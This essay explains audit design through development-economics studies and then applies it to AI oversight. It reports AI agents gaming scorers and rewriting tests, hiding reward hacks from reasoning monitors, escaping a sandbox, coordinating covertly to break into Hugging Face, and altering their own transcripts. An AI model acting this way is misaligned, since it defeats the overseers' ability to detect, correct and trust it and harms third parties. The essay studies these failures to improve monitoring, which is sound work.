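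The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes probably also depend on each other. For example, with back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The reform did not solve the problem of missing reports, as about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, with little difference between the two systems.

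A team that develops AI agents is in the same position as a Gujarat factory if it chooses the automated evaluator and is held responsible for the pass rate. It can try several evaluators and keep the most lenient, perhaps believing that the others were too strict. The equivalent reform would be to have someone else assign the evaluator, and to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of the same cases without first seeing the evaluator's judgements.

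### Digging up village roads in Indonesia

In Gujarat, the checkers measured the same thing as the auditors. Corruption is harder to measure, because the official accounts usually add up. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) instead took samples of the roads the money was meant to pay for.

The study covered 608 villages on the island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded by a World Bank loan paid for the work, and the average project cost about $8,900. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen by lottery, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

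After construction, and separately from the government audits, engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points in each road. They measured the layers of material and multiplied by the road's length and width to estimate how much the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken combined these figures to estimate the true cost, then compared it with the village's accounts. He measured missing spending as the natural logarithm of the reported cost minus that of the estimated cost, which is roughly a percentage difference. For example, if a village reported $8,000 and the estimate was $6,400, about 22% was missing by this measure.

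Some sand and gravel is always lost without any theft, for instance by blowing off a lorry. To estimate this normal loss, the research team built four short test roads and compared the amount of material that went into them with what engineers could later find. They then adjusted their estimates of missing spending for the loss. This adjustment is approximate, so the level of missing spending is less certain than the difference between groups of villages.

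In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected a guaranteed audit. The evidence for this difference of 8.5 percentage points is moderately strong. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time if audits had no effect, and one version of the analysis put it at only 4.8 points. Including culverts, retaining walls and other small works gives a slightly larger and clearer effect.

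The threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, probably caused the fall in missing spending. Spending gaps shrank by similar amounts in the villages audited during construction and in the rest, which were audited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

Village officials hid the missing money by overstating the quantities of materials. Even without the threat of an audit, the prices in their accounts were close to market prices. This makes sense, because the price of a truckload of rocks is much easier to check than the number of truckloads used in a road. A dashboard comparing unit prices across the 608 villages would have made nearly everyone look honest.

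Audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring for the project, which the auditors did not examine. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it than in other villages. The average across all households surveyed was 30%. Olken finds some evidence that these jobs were favours, rather than a way for officials to hire people they trusted to do good work. For example, relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

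### Why village meetings did less

Villagers could already question officials about the accounts at public meetings, but mostly the local elite attended. In some villages, the research team sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it added an anonymous comment form that people could drop into a sealed box.

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and villagers at these meetings were more likely to discuss corruption. But missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. In villages that got only invitations, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, while missing materials did not change. Workers had a stronger personal reason to fight for their pay than anyone had to check the materials, which made up about 70% of spending on the roads.

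The comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points in villages where schools sent them home with children, although some of these estimates could be due to chance. They had no detectable effect where neighbourhood heads handed them out. The completed forms from those villages were also more favourable, even though more money was missing there. The heads had probably given them to people who supported the project. User ratings of an AI agent could mislead in the same way if the team responsible for the agent chooses which users to ask.

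### When an audit deters

In the simplest economic model, an official steals if the gain is larger than the penalty they expect. An audit deters theft when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is the gain, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the probability of getting caught and punished. That probability is lower than the probability of an audit, because an auditor can visit and fail to prove anything.

Suppose an official could steal $700 and would lose $2,000 if punished. With a 4% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is at most $80. If an audit is certain and always leads to punishment, the expected penalty is $2,000, and the official would lose money by stealing. But if an audit is certain and only one in five leads to punishment, the expected penalty is $400, and stealing is still profitable.

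This may explain why so much money went missing in Java even though villages were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. In 38% of villages, officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Findings like these can embarrass an official, but they rarely prove theft. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. In those villages, missing spending fell to an estimated 6%.

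Guaranteed audits were still worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a lower audit probability might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment did not test this.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to select municipalities and audit how they spend federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution. The reduction in Indonesia was larger, at about 30% of the original level. But the Indonesian officials knew that their current project would be audited, while a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited faced only a small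 chance of another audit.

The same model fits the other two cases. Gujarat's regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for the dirtiest plants, and those plants cut their pollution. Chicago had retested classes for years but had punished almost no one, so before 2002 its teachers had little reason to fear a retest.

AI agents fit the model less well, because an audit may detect their misbehaviour without deterring it unless the findings change training or deployment. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. These usually stay fixed while the agent is in use, so it learns nothing from an audit of its transcripts, and a new copy may have no memory of earlier runs.

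An operator could tell its agents that reviewers will check a fifth of their runs, much as the Gujarat auditors knew about the back-checks. This might change how the agents behave, but the operator would have to test whether it does, and whether the effect lasts if the checks never have consequences.

Changes to deployment are more dependable because they don't depend on deterring the agent. The operator can withdraw a model version, remove a permission or stop assigning a type of task on which agents tend to cheat. Audits can also deter the people involved, since a development team that could lose approval for its agent has a reason to look for problems before the auditors do.

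The closest equivalent to a penalty for the agent itself is a lower score during training. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns one point more than doing the task honestly. Reviewers audit 5% of training runs and catch half of the shortcuts in them, or 2.5% of all shortcuts. The penalty for each caught shortcut would have to exceed 40 points (1 ÷ 0.025) before honest work scored higher on average. Even that penalty would apply only to shortcuts that reviewers notice, so training could reward the model for taking shortcuts that are harder to see.

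## A Google training run in which admitted shortcuts fell and hidden ones rose

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model discussed shortcuts much less often, but it failed to mention a larger share of the shortcuts it took.

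The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes with some cuts in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
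| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A chart of the first row would have looked like excellent progress. The other two rows suggest that the model was behaving worse.

The percentages are easy to misread because they measure different things. The 61% fall is in how often hacking-related terms appeared, not how often the model took shortcuts. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the model's reward hacks, not of all its attempts. The 26% rise is in features of the finished solutions that tend to accompany hacking, so it reflects the number of hacks only indirectly.

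Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start. It would have admitted about 89 hacks and stayed silent about 11. If the number of hacks then rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 admitted and 46 silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled while admitted ones fell by only 10%. If the total had stayed at 100, admitted hacks would have fallen by 28%. Neither drop is close to 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still admitted, or about hacks it considered and rejected. The number of silent hacks would have fallen only if the total had fallen by more than 69%.

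In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hack-like solutions, since models can learn to hack more during training without a penalty.

### Why a penalty can remove the admission and leave the shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring system rates each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely.

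Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. Honest attempts score 0.6 on average, because some fail. Rewriting the test always earns 1 point, but the scoring system subtracts that point if the agent's reasoning mentions the rewrite. The agent therefore scores 0 if it admits the rewrite and 1 if it doesn't, which is more than honest attempts score on average.

In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each type of attempt by e^(that type's average score), then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. The table starts with 80% honest attempts, 18% admitted rewrites and 2% silent ones.

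| Rounds of training | Honest | Admitted rewrites | Silent rewrites | All rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 89% | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 84% | 1% | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 42% | under 0.1% | 58% | 58% |

The penalty works at first, and a careful check after two rounds would show that rewrites had nearly halved. After that, silent rewrites spread while admitted ones continue to disappear. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the scoring favours attempts that leave out the admission.

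This result depends on three conditions. The shortcut has to score better than honest work, which it can't do if honest attempts always succeed. Some shortcuts have to be silent early in training, or there is nothing to reinforce; in Google's run, 11.2% were silent at the start. Finally, the model has to be able to take the shortcut without writing about it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this last condition often fails for difficult tasks. Most leading models can do only a limited number of reasoning steps between one piece of text and the next, so for longer reasoning they have to use the text as working memory. A model planning an elaborate sabotage may therefore have to write down part of its plan, while one rewriting a test may not need to. But they warn that a model could write down only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning.

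A penalty based on the agent's actions would not have the same effect. If the scoring system compared the test file with the original and subtracted 1 for any change, both kinds of rewrite would score 0 and honest work would score highest.

### What experiments have found

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known earlier experiments in 2025. They found that a monitor could catch more misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but that training the model against such a monitor could teach it to hide its intentions and keep hacking. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites four later studies that also found this kind of pressure can make reasoning less useful to a monitor.

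Their own experiment shows that reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises it. They trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two answers that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
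- The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward favoured programs that passed some tests and failed at least one.

By the end of training, these models hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read the prompt, the stated aim and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

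These rewards were artificial, since few real ones directly reward a model for breaking its instructions. The monitor also did not see the answers, and a simple word count would have caught the long ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against monitoring written reasoning alone, but not against reading whole transcripts.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model compare attempts with different scores, infer what was being rewarded and describe it. They then added the description to the training prompts. The models began to mention the real reward, in one case writing "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch misbehaviour, rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

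Some pressure on reasoning seems less harmful. Developers often train models to reason more briefly because long reasoning is slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of doing this on three models and did not always find harm. This is plausible because a length limit does not specifically reward a model for leaving out its shortcuts. Developers would still have to check each case.

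Another study weakens the argument that difficult tasks force models to reveal their plans. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring could fail even when a model needed its written reasoning to produce the behaviour. The study covered only harmless behaviours, so it is unclear how often monitoring would fail in this way with dangerous ones.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

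The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

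Ordinary progress in AI may explain part of this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models at OpenAI could solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they could control what their written reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

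Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies, and a model that can hide its reasoning will not necessarily do so. But they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Even if a developer avoids Google's mistake, written reasoning could become less informative with each new model.

Developers may also notice such changes late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its reasoning, but that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

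### Keeping oversight signals out of scoring

The practical rule is to keep any signal used for oversight out of training and performance scoring. Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accidental run as an example of why.

The rule also applies to companies that run agents without training them. Suppose an operator tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one that draws the fewest flags from a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning. Those instructions may make agents more honest, or may just make them write less about what they are doing. Paying a development team for fewer flags would create the same problem, much as star ratings led some English ambulance trusts to alter the response times they recorded. The operator could instead score performance by checking results, for example with hidden tests, which catch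 shortcuts equally well whether or not the agent admits them.

Korbak and colleagues describe less direct ways that training can affect a model's reasoning, even after developers remove the monitor from the scoring system. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answers, so training the answers to look good could also make the reasoning look good. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, the reasoning may influence their ratings and so later training. Showing the reasoning to customers could also pressure a developer to make it look safe.

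Measures of monitorability need similar protection. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring broke down. Disclosure would help outsiders notice a decline, but developers could also start training models to score well on the indicators. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score on the paper's measure by listing every possible factor as an influence on its answer, which would make its reasoning useless to a monitor.

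Korbak and colleagues think that breaking the rule and training a model's reasoning directly could plausibly make the model much safer, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return. The developer would then need evidence of better behaviour from somewhere other than the reasoning, because the training has altered it.

### When developers act on what a monitor finds

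A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds, but if developers discard the model versions it flags, a larger share of those that remain will be versions it cannot catch. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that using a monitor to find and fix exploitable flaws in training tasks might put "evolutionary pressure" on reasoning over many training runs.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 candidate versions of an agent. Sixty are honest, 30 take shortcuts and admit them, and 10 take shortcuts silently. The monitor flags 90% of the versions that admit shortcuts, 18% of the silent ones, and none of the honest ones. The developer discards every flagged version.

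| Type of version | Before | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 60 |
| Admits shortcuts | 30 | 3 |
| Takes shortcuts silently | 10 | 8.2 |

The share of versions that take shortcuts falls from 40% to about 16%, so the developer is right to use the monitor. But among the versions that take shortcuts, the share that are silent rises from 25% to 73%. If the developer builds the next candidates from the survivors, a clean result from the same monitor will be less reassuring.

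Selection of this kind is usually much weaker than a penalty in training. Choosing one version out of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about what the monitor misses. A yes-or-no penalty on each of a million training attempts could supply up to a million bits, enough to teach much more detailed ways of hiding shortcuts. Choosing one version can still do harm if one of the candidates already hides its shortcuts well.

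The effect also depends on how developers respond. Retraining a model until the monitor stops flagging it amounts to applying the penalty directly. Locking the test file so no agent can rewrite it is safer, because it removes the reward for silent rewrites as well as admitted ones. But developers can only fix the flaws they know about, and the ones they miss will tend to be those that models exploit silently.

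The rule still stands despite this objection, but keeping a monitor out of training scores cannot fully protect it. Nobody yet knows how strong this indirect selection is in practice. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion. Such measurements could show how much developers can use a monitor before it becomes unreliable.

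Until then, developers can compare the monitor's flags with an audit of a random sample of runs. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 2% of runs and the audit finds misbehaviour in 4%, so the monitor's recall is 50%. If the monitor correctly flags only 1% of a later version's runs but the audit still finds misbehaviour in 4%, recall has fallen to 25% and the agents are misbehaving as often as before. The audit would become less useful for this comparison if developers also used its results to choose between versions.

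## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other forbidden messages since May, and some staff had noticed. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests.

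The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. It also turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the most the models could do. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other and, by exploiting security flaws, to reach the internet.

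### Eight weeks of warnings

The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff or systems noticed | How OpenAI treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
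| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found an unauthorised user in it | A security incident: staff rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
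| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

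Staff fixed real faults on 5 July when they took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the store also cleared the message board, the most visible symptom. But agents set up a new board on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they kept some access until 13 July.

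Staff compared the two companies' records and immediately saw that they matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

### Why nobody joined the signals

Each early signal had an ordinary explanation. A network scan is unsurprising during a hacking test, which may be why the on-call staff let the run continue, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. An overloaded server with a security flaw is also a familiar problem, and responders ask how the intruder got in and how to keep it out. They have less reason to ask why so many separate agents were using the server at once.

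The knowledge was also split between groups. The team that saw the messages in May knew that agents were communicating. In June, responders worked out that agents in the ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. Similarly, at Stafford Hospital, the regulator knew about alerts that the regional authority had not yet heard of.

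The June scan and the July outage involved the same kind of test, the same package store and the same message board, but somebody had to read the case notes to see that. A monthly total of security alerts would not have shown the connection, because it would have counted each incident as one alert, probably resolved.

OpenAI acknowledges that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

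### About 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

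Most of these agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

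The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version checked only the flag. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and a dashboard of test scores would have counted that cheating as success.

In the hospital cases, complaints from patients, relatives or staff helped force an investigation. In this case, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. A few agents refused to take part, and one talked the others out of emailing a dataset's owner under false pretences, but they raised their objections with other agents or kept them in their own reasoning.

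The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents on the board may have been unusually willing to join in, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The high rate of joining therefore doesn't show how a typical agent would have responded.

### How the investigators checked their coverage

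The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. It then supplied more transcripts, chosen with a simple search for use of the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the board's messages, a sample of 100 would have contained one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time. The set therefore probably included the agents that wrote more than 95% of the messages, although some transcripts had gaps.

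With the larger set's better coverage, the investigators discovered on their third visit that some agents had successfully altered entries in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

Their account still has weaknesses. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and the agreed date range excluded the events in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

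Earlier incidents of this kind were also outside the scope. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit of 16 November alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing and accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). The count is hard to interpret without the records, because it could include anything from a brief breach of the rules to another break-in.

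### Why separate runs cannot show coordination

A dashboard usually measures each run separately and then adds up or averages the results, so it can completely miss coordination between runs.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 agents, and every agent writes one note to a shared store and reads one note from it. In the first fleet, each agent reads its own note, which it wrote as a reminder. In the second, each agent reads a note from a different agent. Both dashboards show one note written and one read per agent, and 1,000 of each across the fleet. No average, total or ranking of these figures can distinguish the fleets, because they differ in who wrote the note that each agent read.

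The example is close to what happened in training at OpenAI. Agents sometimes left notes in shared systems as a form of memory, or to test the system. When other agents found the notes, some realised they could use the same place to communicate.

Dividing the work also made individual runs look less important than they were. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and another used the access to run commands, while others built tools or kept track of who was doing what. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that coordinator.

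Some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments that might show the others how to cheat, even though the experiments were likely to crash their sandboxes. On a dashboard, such a run would look like an ordinary failure.

An operator could measure coordination by counting how often one agent reads something another wrote. For agents that are supposed to work alone, the normal count should be zero, so even a small number would be worth investigating. The operator would have to exclude legitimate sharing, such as when one agent downloads a software package and another reuses it. It would also need to know which agent made each request. That is harder to work out from the package store's records for May and June, when many of OpenAI's agents used the same login.

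### The tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The imbalance is even larger than it looks. Compared with the size of each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved:

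(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with solvable tasks may have finished sooner and had less time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use it. But both explanations suggest looking at agents that have a lot of time and no honest way to succeed.

OpenAI could have listed the 198 tasks before July, since it already had the scores. The overall success rate would have hidden them, because it is the same whether 22% of tasks fail every time or every task fails 22% of the time. Sorting the results by task would have shown the difference and given reviewers a reason to read the transcripts of those 198 tasks first.

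Some of the solved tasks may have been impossible too. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. Only 198 tasks remained unsolved by any model, so if the estimate is right, models had obtained correct flags for at least 71 tasks by some other route. A scorer that checked only the flag would have recorded those as successes.

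### The monitors that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to check the written reasoning in many of its main training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. The agents in these evaluations were attempting hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than usual, and many ran for days, so monitoring them was especially important. A report on the monitors' flags would have shown nothing wrong with the ExploitGym agents, because the monitors had not read any of their transcripts.

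OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, in remarks such as "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

But the estimate is probably too favourable to the monitors OpenAI had at the time, because during the investigation OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve their recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The estimate that a chart could have caught Harold Shipman in 1985 has a similar weakness, because it relied on data compiled after his conviction. A fairer test would run the monitors exactly as they were on 7 July over the same transcripts and report how many false alarms they raised on ordinary runs.

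An alert also has to change what people do. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued.

OpenAI's new rules address this more directly than better monitors would. They include the following:

- Monitors must cover all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, they must cover all other use with tools as well.
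- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour.
- If responders to a serious alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the behaviours that can trigger escalation.

The rule about pausing reverses what happened in June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If serious alerts are often false, the rule could repeatedly interrupt large experiments, and staff might respond by raising the threshold for what counts as serious. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

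### A chart that might have helped

At least one summary figure would have shown the problem. After the incident, OpenAI used its monitors to search old transcripts from a training run that had contributed to the research model. The rate at which agents probed systems outside their task had risen over the run. Some of this probing had earned the model higher scores, so training had reinforced it.

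The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data with other agents, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

Suppose that throughout training, the number of runs containing an unauthorised message stays at 100 in every 100,000, but the number in which the message shares data rises from one to ten. A chart of all unauthorised messages would stay flat while the serious ones increased tenfold. Even if the monitor classified every message in every transcript correctly, adding the categories together would hide the increase.

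OpenAI could therefore have had a warning before the July tests if it had charted the serious messages. The chart would not have shown which agents were working together, but a clear rise would have been a good reason to read some of the messages. However, OpenAI chose these categories after it knew what the agents had done. It could still have decided in advance to count messages between agents, because it had always meant most of them to work alone.

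### Altered entries in the transcripts

Investigators needed accurate transcripts to reconstruct the incident, but agents had altered some of them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had altered the record of a command or its result. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations they found were small tests like this one. They also found agents trying to edit or delete older entries, but none that succeeded.

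The agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly thought would read their transcripts. The investigators saw very little reasoning about hiding from humans.

OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the system had saved it. The log would then be an accurate copy of a false message. Phoenix's scheduling database had the same flaw, since it correctly stored the false dates schedulers typed in. The accounts are also compatible if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received.

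They conflict if OpenAI means that its monitors would always have seen the true commands and results, and if the monitors read those same transcripts. Neither report settles this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The disagreement matters little for the main events of July, because an agent had to prepare each alteration and the preparations were visible in its transcript. Agents also described what they were doing in their written reasoning and showed no interest in falsifying it. But an agent could use such alterations to hide its later actions, and successful concealment would be hard to find. The investigators think they would have seen some intermediate attempts if that had happened, but they cannot rule it out.

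Protecting a log from later edits is a well-understood problem. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and from the code before it:

*c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ),

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is almost impossible to reproduce from a different text. If somebody changes entry 500, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An auditor who has kept a copy of the latest code somewhere else can then tell that the log has changed.

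This method cannot detect an entry that was false when the system saved it. That requires a second record from a system the agent does not control. For example, if a transcript shows an agent printing a word while the network's own records show it sending a large file, one of them must be wrong. OpenAI is adding sensors on the machines that host the sandboxes, and separate network controls, which could provide such records.

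The second record needs separate protection as well. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The investigators analysed a copy of the message board from 20 July. They think it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but by then the agents had enough access to do so.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

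The message board cannot show how much agents influence one another, because the agents that found it were probably already inclined to cheat. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which agents see another agent's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents could still point out the fault, or hand in a correct solution and accept the failed test. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore nearly always cheated.

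Some agents could also read a shared file of their teammates' earlier work. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The table combines results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
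| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat assessed by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The "accepted" label seems to act partly as permission. Agents copied the same code much more often when the file marked it as accepted, and some cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team file and no such sentence. But agents also learn a working method from seeing a cheat, which may be why many copied one even after a reviewer had rejected it.

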